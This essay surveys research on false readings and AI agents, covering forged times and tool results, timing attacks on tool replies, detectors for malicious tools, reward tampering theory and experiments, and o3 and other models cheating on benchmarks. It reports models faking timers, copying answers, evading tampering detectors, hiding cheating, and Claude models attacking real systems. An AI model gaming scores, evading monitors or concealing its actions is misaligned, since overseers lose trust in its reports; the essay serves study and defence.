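In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) forged the time for three command-line coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. All three ran on GPT-6.1 Sol. Every run started in a fresh, isolated environment with no internet access.

In one test, a note in a file gave a false date. The agents' tasks depended on the date: they had to renew a certificate or respect a change freeze, a period when nobody may alter a system. The note did not affect the agents' actions in any of 30 runs, because each agent ran the computer's date command and used the system clock. In the other test, a tool returned a false time, and the agents accepted it in all 15 runs without checking a second source. In 15 control runs, the tool returned the true time and the agents used the correct date.

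The samples are small, with five runs per combination of agent and task. Li and colleagues point out that five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57 per cent, so they report only that they saw no exception. Pooling the 15 runs would raise that lower limit to about 80 per cent, but this assumes that the three agents behave alike. A different model might behave differently in both tests.

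Li and colleagues had expected that any text could set an agent's date, and the first test proved them wrong. What protected the agents was the model's habit of running a command, though, and nothing in the harness enforced it. An agent without access to a command line has no system clock to turn to. The system clock is also just another reading. On a computer that had accepted a false time from the internet, as macOS and Ubuntu did in the experiments described earlier, the date command could have confirmed the forged note. So the first test shows which source these agents prefer, and says little about whether they can recognise a false one. (Li and colleagues want the harness to supply the time itself, a design that a later section discusses.)

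### False results from searches, summaries and sums

Agents from the GPT-4o generation already trusted tool replies too readily. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave such agents a history in which they had called a tool with a wrong value. The agents tended to trust the reply and carry on, even though it answered the wrong query. The mistake cut the share of tasks completed by 13.6 percentage points for a small version of Qwen2.5 and by nearly as much, 13.0 points, for a version ten times larger.

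The broadest test so far is by Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, who falsified the results of three tools for 14 models:

- Web search, with 418 factual questions. The researchers rewrote real search results so that they contained a plausible wrong answer, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor.
- A sub-agent, meaning a second language model that summarised documents for the first. One headline claim in each summary was false.
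- A code executor, with 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems.

Yang and colleagues report the *adoption rate*, which is how often an agent's final answer contained the false content. Adopting a false answer is reasonable when the agent can't answer the question alone, because tools are meant to supply missing knowledge. The researchers therefore also report the *override rate*, which is the adoption rate on questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

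| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. In arithmetic, the override rate ranged from 4.7 per cent for Muse Glimmer to 60.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano, which solved 93.6 per cent of the problems on its own. On a subset of the search questions, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted roughly half of the false answers and had override rates between 33 and 40 per cent.

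Even the override rate overstates the fault a little. A model's memory of who governs Germany may be out of date, and a search result that contradicts it is usually more reliable. But outdated memory doesn't excuse the errors in arithmetic or on facts that never change. On those facts, the override rate for searches was still above one half. All 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading falsified search results.

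Agents repeated implausible false answers less often than plausible ones. When falsified search results contained an absurd substitution, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, agents repeated it in 12.6 per cent of cases. Errors from different tools also combine. Six of the models did tasks in which they had to look up a fact and then calculate with it. Their accuracy was above 98 per cent when the tools returned correct results and between 20 and 26 per cent when both returned false ones.

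One comparison suggests that whether a model accepts a false result depends on the result's source as well as its content. Six models adopted 40.2 per cent of false arithmetic results when they came from a tool call, but only 1.8 per cent when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. The two conditions also differed in which tools the model could use, so the source may not explain the whole gap. For web searches the source made almost no difference, perhaps because a model can't redo a search from memory as it can a sum.

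### Doubt that doesn't change the answer

Many of the agents that gave a false answer had produced reasoning that pointed to a problem. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models, which write out their working in full, in the arithmetic runs that ended with the false result. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 per cent of these runs for one model and 96 per cent for the other, and it contained the correct value in 73 and 64 per cent respectively. Across the search and arithmetic runs in which the 14 models adopted false content, only 4.2 per cent of the final answers included a warning to the user, or 1.5 per cent without Muse Glimmer.

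Agents also called their tools more often when the results were false, especially in arithmetic. Repeating the calculation was little use, because the researchers altered every number the executor returned. An agent could instead have discovered that the executor was unreliable by running a sum with a known answer, such as 2 + 2.

Evidence from the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes on its way to each word, supports this. In three models, a simple classifier trained on these activations told correct arithmetic results from false ones almost perfectly. So the information needed to reject a false result was probably present, at least for sums, but it didn't determine the answer. Shifting the activations toward the pattern associated with false results made the models adopt fewer of them, but improved accuracy only in some cases. A strong shift also made answers worse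 on problems where the tool was right.

Simpler remedies had small effects, and with any one of them agents still accepted most false search results. An instruction to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered the adoption rate for false results from 75.4 to 70.0 per cent for searches and from 40.2 to 30.4 per cent for arithmetic, with almost no loss when the results were correct. An instruction to compare results with prior knowledge worked better for searches (67.6 per cent) but made agents reject some correct results. Labelling a search result as having low reliability and telling the agent to take the label into account left adoption at 70.3 per cent. The best training method cut adoption by at most 4.7 points.

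### When a tool is worse than no tool

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent does worse with false information from a tool than with none. They kept the agent, the prompt and the permitted actions the same and changed only what the tool returned: correct evidence, misleading evidence or nothing. The main task was to answer questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. Answers were scored from 0 to 100 by how closely their words matched those of the correct answer.

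Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 44.8 with correct evidence, 22.3 with no evidence and 4.7 when the tool kept returning passages from the wrong pages. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 in the same three conditions. Scores were also highest with correct tool output, lower with none and lowest with wrong output in a fact-checking task and in a small test with a calculator.

From these scores one can work out how much tampering makes a tool not worth using. If a fraction p of tasks meets persistently misleading evidence and the rest meet correct evidence, the tool helps on average only as long as

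p < (score with correct evidence − score with none) ÷ (score with correct evidence − score with misleading evidence)

The limit is 56 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B (22.5 ÷ 40.1) and 21 per cent for GPT-4o (13.1 ÷ 63.0). Models with more built-in knowledge gain less from a tool that returns correct readings and can lose more when the readings are false.

However, much of the drop in scores may come from agents that never reached an answer, and only part from agents that believed a false one. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps when the evidence was misleading, so many runs probably ended while the agent was still searching. In the fact-checking task, accuracy fell to 11 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing. Even in a milder test, where the passages were on the right topic but lacked the answer, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 9.5, compared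 with 22.3 when it had no passages.

Agents recovered much better when the tampering stopped. When only the first search returned misleading evidence and later ones returned correct evidence, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, close to its normal 44.8. GPT-4o also coped well with a single misleading result, and its performance collapsed only when the misleading results continued. Someone who can falsify one reply therefore has much less power over an agent that keeps searching than someone who controls the source, unless the agent has already done something irreversible.

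Like Yang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that agents can express doubt without acting on it. When Qwen2.5-7B hedged more in its first step, it was more likely to fail. They also tried a filter that repeated each query and accepted the evidence only if the replies agreed. Under heavy tampering, the filter rejected nearly all the misleading passages, but scores improved only a little because the agent then had to answer from memory. Llama-3.1-8B performed worse with the filter. A tamperer who returned the same false reply every time would presumably get past it.

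These models are all old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), so their scores shouldn't be used to predict how current agents would perform. The comparison with no evidence is worth keeping, because a test that only compares good tools with bad ones can't show when an agent should use no tool at all.

### Genuine replies in a different order

Every reply in the experiments above was false or irrelevant. *ChronosAttack* (Vashagh, 2026) instead delayed some replies without changing their content, much as the adversary in the Atari experiments held back genuine rewards. An agent that calls several tools at once often reads the replies as they arrive, so briefly delaying one changes the order in which the agent reads the evidence.

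The agent had to choose between three providers based on three replies. In the first scenario, cloud backup, the reply about reliability normally came first, and a delay of 136 milliseconds made it last. In the second, shipping, a delay of 66 milliseconds swapped the first two replies. The prompt included instructions to weigh all the evidence together and ignore the order. Vashagh ran each combination 30 times and counted how often the model chose the provider that the attacker wanted.

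| Model | Backup: normal order | Backup: delayed | Shipping: normal order | Shipping: delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 83.3% | 10% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.7% | 93.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 6.7% | 100% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 20% |

The delays worked as intended on GPT-5.6 Sol and, in one scenario, on Claude. They made Gemini less likely to make the attacker's choice. DeepSeek's changes are too small to interpret, since a separate set of 15 runs with the normal shipping order gave 33.3 per cent instead of 13.3. Vashagh found the two delayed orders by experimenting on the GPT model and then used them unchanged on the others. Another order might have worked on Claude or DeepSeek, so the table can't be used to rank the models. The results suggest that an attacker has to know which model they are attacking, as was true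 of the targeted attacks on reinforcement learners.

The effect also appeared when Claude received all three backup replies in a single message. It chose the attacker's provider in none of ten runs with the normal order and in all ten runs with the other order.

Vashagh tested two defences. The first waits for every reply and then presents them in a fixed order. This reduced the attacker's success with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude to zero. The attacker no longer controls the order, but the designer's fixed order may still decide the outcome, and someone has to set a time limit for missing replies. The second defence asks the model to decide under all six possible orders and accepts a choice only if at least four agree. Claude split three to three in every backup trial, so the defence made no choice. That seems right for a decision that depends on the order of the evidence. The split also suggests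 that the options were closely matched, and the model might choose a clear favourite however the replies were delayed. The number of orders to try grows quickly, to 120 for five replies and 5,040 for seven.

A signature on each reply would not expose the tampering, just as it would not expose a delayed time signal. Ordinary network delays also vary by tens of milliseconds, so even without an attacker, an agent in production could make different choices on the same evidence from one day to the next.

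With longer delays, the content itself also goes out of date. *AgentTime* (2026) cites a test called TicToc, in which agents had to judge whether information from an earlier tool call was too old to use. They kept failing even when they had time stamps.

### What a detector can catch

If agents don't reliably question their tools, a separate detector might do it for them. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) built Trust-Bench, a benchmark for detecting tools that behave plausibly while the agent tries them out and do harm only on the final call. Its 1,970 episodes include malicious and harmless versions of the same tasks. In each episode, the agent makes three trial calls, and the detector then allows or blocks the final one. The harm comes from what that call does rather than from a false reading, but the detector must still judge how far a tool's past replies justify trust.

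Existing safeguards did badly, and three of them allowed every malicious call. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge without special training, missed 22 per cent of the malicious calls and blocked 80 per cent of the normal ones. Yan and colleagues then trained their own detector, which summarises warnings and inconsistencies from the trial calls and weighs them with the details of the final call. Its best version missed 4.2 per cent of the malicious calls and blocked 5.0 per cent of the normal ones. The comparison somewhat favours this detector, because it had trained on similar episodes and the other safeguards were designed for different threats.

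The history of the tool's behaviour was essential. A version of the detector that used only the final call still caught 95.5 per cent of the malicious calls, but it also blocked 89 per cent of the normal ones.

On unfamiliar tools from two other benchmarks, the detector missed 2.4 per cent of malicious calls and blocked 25.5 per cent of normal ones. Whether that is tolerable depends on how common malicious calls are. If one call in a thousand were malicious, a detector with these error rates would block about 260 normal calls for every malicious one it stopped, and a user would surely switch it off. The tools in Trust-Bench also left traces that the detector could use. In one published example, both consistency checks during the trial calls had reported a mismatch. If a tool answered perfectly throughout the trial calls, the detector would have only the final call to judge by, and it blocked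 almost everything when it had only that call.

### When the instructions are wrong about the surroundings

In the experiments so far, agents trusted their tools too much. Anthropic described the opposite error in September 2026, in an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Although nobody had tampered with anything, the instructions misled the models about whether their targets were real.

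The tools returned plenty of evidence that the systems were real. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Anthropic later showed each tool result from that run, by itself, to fresh copies of the same model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be real. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly treated about 1 per cent as signs of the real internet. For 72 per cent of its actions, it placed the results inside a simulation, and for the other 27 per cent it did not address the question. The 79 and 1 per cent figures aren't quite comparable, because the fresh copies had to answer the question and the original model did not.

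The false statement only partly explains the model's behaviour. Anthropic replayed the run from a point just before the decision to publish and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that it might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it published about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from publishing by the original route. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it was allowed to attack. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and the models' belief that they were in a simulation. It now also attributes them to biased reasoning and recklessness.

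In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in roughly 30 per cent of runs, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Because these replays really were simulations, Anthropic is cautious about drawing predictions from them.

The mistake could also mislead safeguards. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. A monitor that relies on the agent's account of its environment has no independent reading to check that account against. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour.

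## What if the agent itself alters the measurement?

In nearly every case so far, something outside the agent caused the false reading. But an agent scored on a reading can also change the reading itself instead of improving the quantity being measured, and the score doesn't show which it did. For example, a coding agent might be scored on the reported running time of its program. It might take a day to cut that time from ten seconds to five by improving the program, but only a minute to cut it to almost nothing by altering the timer, if it has access to it.

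An agent's objective gives it a motive to tamper with the measurement, and it may already have the access that an outside attacker would have to gain, because it often works on the machine that records its score. An agent in training also gets many attempts, and training reinforces whatever raised the reading, even if the agent first did it by accident. A forged GPS signal misleads the vehicle that receives it, but an agent that changes its own score may know the true situation, so giving it better information would not fix the problem.

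### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021, first released in 2019) distinguishes two kinds of tampering by an agent. *Reward function tampering* changes the program that converts information about the world into a reward, or the human feedback that shapes this program. *Input tampering* changes only the information the program receives. The paper's hypothetical example of input tampering is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. Like the vehicle in the first section, it receives full reward in the wrong place, but here nobody has forged a signal.

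An agent can also earn an undeserved reward without tampering. A cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of rubbish it picks up can tip out its bin and pick up the same rubbish again. The measurement is accurate, but the designer chose the wrong thing to measure, so preventing tampering would not fix the problem.

The analysis uses diagrams in which an arrow runs from one thing to another if the first can influence the second. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows from the agent's actions to its reward. Three chains matter here:

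- action → state of the world → reward
- action → reward function → reward
- action → sensor → observation → reward

The designer wants the agent to earn its reward by changing the world, so the proposed remedies try to remove the causal paths to reward that run through the reward function and the sensor. A causal diagram can prove that an agent has no reason to tamper, but not that it has one, because an arrow represents only a possible influence.

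### Removing the reason to rewrite the reward function

An ordinary agent tries to maximise the rewards it will observe, whatever function produces them at the time. One remedy is to make the agent score all future states with the reward function it has now. If Rₖ is the function in force at step k, the agent maximises

Rₖ(next state) + Rₖ(the state after that) + …

Later reward functions don't appear in this sum, so the agent can't raise the total directly by rewriting one. Rewriting one can still affect the total indirectly, because it would change what the agent does later.

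Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The user corrects the function when the agent walks past, and the agent can also alter it by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary agent alters the function to reward both objects and collects both. An agent that uses its present function and foresees the effect of a correction avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though its present function will guide all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user or step on the squares, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

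So this remedy can produce an agent that resists correction, unless the designer also makes it disregard how its function might change. Even then, the argument holds only if the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the function itself, and the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second condition fails if other parties can inspect the function, since the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

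Another approach is to make the agent learn what the user intends without letting its own actions bias what it learns. The agent can treat the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed but unknown goal, so that it gains only by making the evidence more informative. Seeking better evidence is usually welcome, though the agent could do so by interrogating the user forcefully. The designer also has to specify how feedback relates to what the user wants, and a mistake there could make the agent dismiss a genuine correction. Alternatively, the agent can pursue the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. It then has to predict what would have happened under that policy, which can take a lot of computation.

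### Removing the reason to fake the inputs

A reward function that depends on the whole history of observations and actions can give no reward to an agent that has tampered with its sensor. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But the function in their argument rewards the agent for following that policy, and a designer who already knew the policy could program it into the agent directly.

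A more practical proposal bases the reward on the agent's estimate of the state of the world instead of its latest observation. A car that had exploited the GPS bug would still expect to see the wrong street through its camera, so its estimate would place it far from the destination and it would receive no reward. For this to work, the reward function has to interpret the estimate correctly, and some observations have to reveal where the car really is. The car must also have no reason to corrupt its estimates, which requires it to disregard future changes to its predictive model, much as the diamond collector disregarded changes to its reward function. Even then, the method offers little protection against an outsider who forges the signal convincingly, because the estimate would be wrong.

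If an agent guides its actions with the same sensor that its reward function uses, faking the readings partly blinds the agent, which gives it some reason not to fake them. Giving the reward function its own sensor removes that deterrent. A separate sensor is probably still the better choice if the agent can't reach it, but not if the agent can.

### A score made of movable blocks

These arguments concern what an ideal agent would have reason to do. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world that researchers at DeepMind built to see what trained agents actually do. Ordinary simulations deliver the reward through a channel that the agent can't touch. In REALab, the reward is the distance between two blocks in the same room as the agent, and the agent can push the blocks or carry them away. Moving one block falsifies a single reading, while moving the other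 falsifies every later one.

The underlying model extends the corruption function from the section on learning agents to a supervisor's answers. At each step the agent acts and may also query the supervisor. The agent can influence how the answer is corrupted, because the corruption depends on the state of the world, which the agent's actions change.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this world to test a remedy. Instead of rewarding results, a supervisor rates how good an action is, taking its long-term consequences into account, and the agent learns to choose the action with the highest rating. In the *decoupled* version, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor to rate the other.

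Suppose honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. If the agent asks about the action it has just taken, it observes 1 for work and 10 for tampering, and learns to tamper. Now suppose the two actions are independent and the agent tampers with probability q. The average ratings it observes are

work: 1 + 10q

tampering: 0 + 10q

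Work stays ahead by 1 however often the agent tampers, because the false bonus goes equally to both.

This holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every rating. An agent that could raise the rating for one particular answer would still gain by doing so. If tampering replaced every rating with the same number, the agent would learn nothing. The supervisor also has to know which actions are good in the long run. In the experiments, the supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards, and most human supervisors could not judge actions as well.

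The agents had to collect apples, some of which were behind a locked door. The table shows the results after training, with ranges where Uesato and colleagues tried two learning methods.

| Feedback | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Rating of the action taken | 18–26% | 9.5–13.4 |
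| Decoupled rating | 6–12% | 11.9–13.7 |
| Reward the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent was presumably accidental. Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with ratings, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. Agents that received ratings for their own actions collected apples as intended, but tampered when they happened to come near a block. They considered only the next rating, so they had no reason to look for one. In a task where a single action was enough to tamper, ratings alone might help much less.

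Uesato and colleagues trained the detector on labelled examples, and it caught every new case of tampering by an ordinary agent. They then penalised a new agent whenever the detector indicated tampering, and ended the episode if the indication was strong. The new agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. The detector's accuracy on past tampering predicted poorly how it would perform against an agent that gained by evading it.

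### When the timer was the score

Language models began to do similar things on realistic programming tasks. In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* collected examples from its tests of AI agents, many of them from OpenAI's o3. One task was to write a fast routine for a graphics processor, scored partly by running time. o3's program copied the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated. It also stopped that software from measuring the real running time, so the routine appeared almost infinitely fast. People who attempted METR's tasks for comparison occasionally cheated too, by not starting the clock on time.

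o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which works out at about 30 per cent of runs. METR's main explanation is that agents could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have suggested the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different. METR did not test these explanations separately.

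Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain the cheating. After one such plan, METR asked o3 ten times whether it followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on a task about speeding up a training program. When the prompt presented the work as help for scientists, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts.

A software engineer later repeated that task with o3 and an AI judge, which found cheating in all ten runs. Clearer instructions didn't help, but a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the count to three in ten. When the engineer reworded the task as an ordinary request from a colleague, o3 went back to cheating. The obvious shortcut in this task is to copy the finished model instead of training one. The timer then accurately measures a program that has skipped the work, so an agent can cheat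 on a speed task without tampering with the timer.

### How often do newer models cheat?

The more recent tests measure cheating in general, of which tampering with a measurement is only one kind. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) presents a suite of eight settings. In one, a customer service agent has to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the test is whether it leaves the link out more often for angry customers. Doing so falsifies the average rating without changing any individual rating. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota by recording invalid sales. In a third, one of the tests for a program expects a wrong answer, and the model cheats by writing code that passes it. Here the model exploits a measurement that was already wrong and does not tamper with it.

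Every leading model tested, most of them from 2025, cheated at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 cheated most and two Claude models cheated least. The suite's main contribution is a comparison of four open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. This training raised the rate of cheating by 32 to 170 per cent. Averaged over the models, the increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since models without the training sometimes made too little progress to be able to cheat. Letting models give up on a task, or telling them not to exploit a particular weakness, reduced cheating substantially but did not end it.

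The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model the institute checked for cheating in cybersecurity tests attempted to cheat. Four of them did so in between 9.1 and 14.1 per cent of 475 runs each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. The models often failed to admit what they had done or to mention it in their written reasoning, so asking an agent whether it altered its score is a weak check.

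The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the percentage of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds figures of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These large differences, including the one between Google's two models, suggest that training capable agents need not make them cheat often.

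How much of this is tampering with a measurement isn't clear. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan's definition includes interfering with the scorer, but also overstepping a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using, but the storage reading was still correct. Reward Hacking in the Wild's collection of user complaints, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, does separate the categories. Of 3,607 reports, an AI classifier labelled 87 as falsified metrics and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't show how often tampering happens, because users are least likely to notice it when it succeeds.

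A low score could also mean that the remaining cheating is harder to see. METR warned in 2025 that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat more subtly, as happened with the agent that moved its blocks a little at a time. METR preferred to use the monitor's findings to fix the scoring software.

Leaving a loophole open does further harm when agents work together, because cheating can spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94 per cent cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents still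 cheated.

### Telling real success from falsified reports

When several sensors all indicate success, either the agent has succeeded or it has falsified every one of them, and you can't tell which from the readings alone. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets built to test whether a detector can distinguish the two cases.

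Each dataset has a trusted part, made up of simple cases whose measurements are known to be right, and an untrusted part, in which some measurements may be false. The detector is not given the correct answers for the untrusted cases, but it can use a language model that has learned to predict the measurements, including the falsified ones. Researchers hope that a model that correctly predicts a false reading must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal activations.

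In the simplest dataset, short programs may remove a diamond from a vault. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its list of contents. A program can steal the diamond, leave an equally hard rock and falsify the other two checks. In the untrusted training data, the diamond was missing in a fifth of the cases where all three readings were positive. The other datasets contain stories about an AI that may deceive an auditor about its profits, an artificial text-editing puzzle, and computer functions that pass their tests but may still be wrong. The researchers constructed the discrepancies themselves, so no agent did any real tampering.

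The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random real success above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The most consistent method learns from cases in which the measurements disagree. If an agent falsifies two sensors but fails to falsify the third, a detector can learn from the disagreement what such attempts look like, then search for them where all three sensors agree. This method did best on the stories and clearly beat simple baselines on the puzzle, but scored well below a detector trained on the true answers. On the diamonds, four methods beat the baselines, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to that detector's score.

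None of the new methods did significantly better than the baselines on the computer functions. Roger and colleagues regard this dataset as the closest to a problem that developers would soon face, and the diamonds as the least realistic, so the results were weakest on the most relevant dataset. The function dataset also lacks failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence behind. A skilled agent might not produce any either, and a detector that relies on such examples would then have little to learn from.

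Later experiments on tool results, described in the previous section, offer some encouragement, because a classifier could detect false arithmetic results from a model's activations. But that classifier was trained on examples with known answers, which a designer lacks when tampering goes unnoticed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting detectable cheats in realistic programming tasks, so that software can reliably recognise when an agent uses one. This gives a trustworthy count without a human or AI judge, but only of the planted cheats.

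## What can authentication prove about a signal?

The detectors in the last section look for signs of tampering in the measurements. Authentication instead tags a reading with something a forger can't produce. How much this helps depends on what the recipient wants to know: who sent the reading, whether anyone changed it on the way, whether it is recent, or whether it is true.

A digital signature settles the first two. The sender calculates it from the message and a secret *private key*, and anyone can check it with the matching *public key*. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails. (Strictly, a valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed this exact message, so a thief who copies the key can sign just as well as its owner.)

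A valid signature doesn't show that a message is recent, as with the delayed time signals described earlier. One remedy is a *nonce*, a random number that the recipient sends with its request and the sender has to include in the signed reply. The reply then can't be older than the request. A recipient that can't send anything has to compare a time stamp in the message with its own clock. Neither method shows that the message is true, because the sender may be lying or have a faulty instrument.

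### How Galileo authenticates its navigation data

A satellite receiver can't send a nonce, because navigation signals travel only one way. The signal also has little room for authentication data. Galileo's authentication service, OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication), has 40 bits every two seconds, according to Fernandez-Hernandez's *Galileo OSNMA* (2025). At that rate, a typical 512-bit digital signature would take about 26 seconds to send.

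OSNMA therefore uses few signatures and relies mostly on *tags*, which are short codes calculated from the data and a secret key. The drawback is that checking a tag takes the same key as making one, so anyone who can check tags can also forge them. OSNMA gets round this by keeping each key secret until the tags made with it have reached the receivers. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) describe the process:

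1. The satellites broadcast navigation data and a tag made with a key that is still secret.
2. The receiver stores the data and the tag.
3. About 30 seconds later, the satellites broadcast the key.
4. The receiver checks the key. The keys form a chain, and applying a one-way function to a new key gives the one released before it. The function is practically impossible to reverse, so nobody can work out the next key from the old ones. The chain starts from a root key that carries an ordinary digital signature.
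5. The receiver calculates the tag again from the stored data and the released key. If the result matches the stored tag, the data is genuine.

The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) requires a receiver to verify at least 40 bits of tag for each set of data, so a forger who guessed the tag would succeed about once in a trillion attempts.

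The weak point is the receiver's clock. Once a key is public, anyone can use it to make a valid tag for false data, so the receiver must use its clock to check that the data arrived before the key was released. Suppose the satellites release a key at 12:00:30, and five seconds later a forger uses it to tag false data. A receiver with the right time rejects the data, but one whose clock is 40 seconds slow accepts it, because its clock shows 11:59:55.

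The guidelines therefore require a clock that is accurate to within 15 seconds. For some tags, whose keys stay secret for another 300 seconds, an error of up to 165 seconds is acceptable. A receiver with a less certain clock must not use OSNMA at all. An ordinary quartz clock that drifts by nine seconds a day would exceed the 15-second limit in less than two days and the 165-second limit in about 18 days.

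This clock must get its time from a source other than the satellites. According to the guidelines, a time calculated from authenticated data is not itself authenticated. A receiver that kept correcting its clock from delayed signals could fall behind by a few seconds at a time until it accepted forged data. Anderson, Lo and Walter (2024), in *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers*, call for an onboard clock independent of satellite navigation, and prove that their synchronisation methods are secure against an adversary who can delay signals. For connected devices, the guidelines suggest a secure internet time service, so a satellite receiver's security may depend on the internet.

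### Genuine data with a false position

OSNMA authenticates what the satellites broadcast, such as their orbits and clock corrections, but not when the signals arrive. *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (2025) points out that the check depends only on whether the data, tag and key are genuine and belong together, provided the clock meets the requirement. Genuine signals can therefore pass even if someone has delayed them slightly. A delay of a thousandth of a second is well within the permitted 15 seconds, but it adds 300 kilometres to a measured distance.

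OSNMA still makes spoofing considerably harder. Nobody can predict the tags, so a forger can't prepare a complete counterfeit signal in advance and has to relay parts of the real one. EUSPA, the EU agency that runs the service, acknowledges in *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* that OSNMA does not prevent spoofing or jamming.

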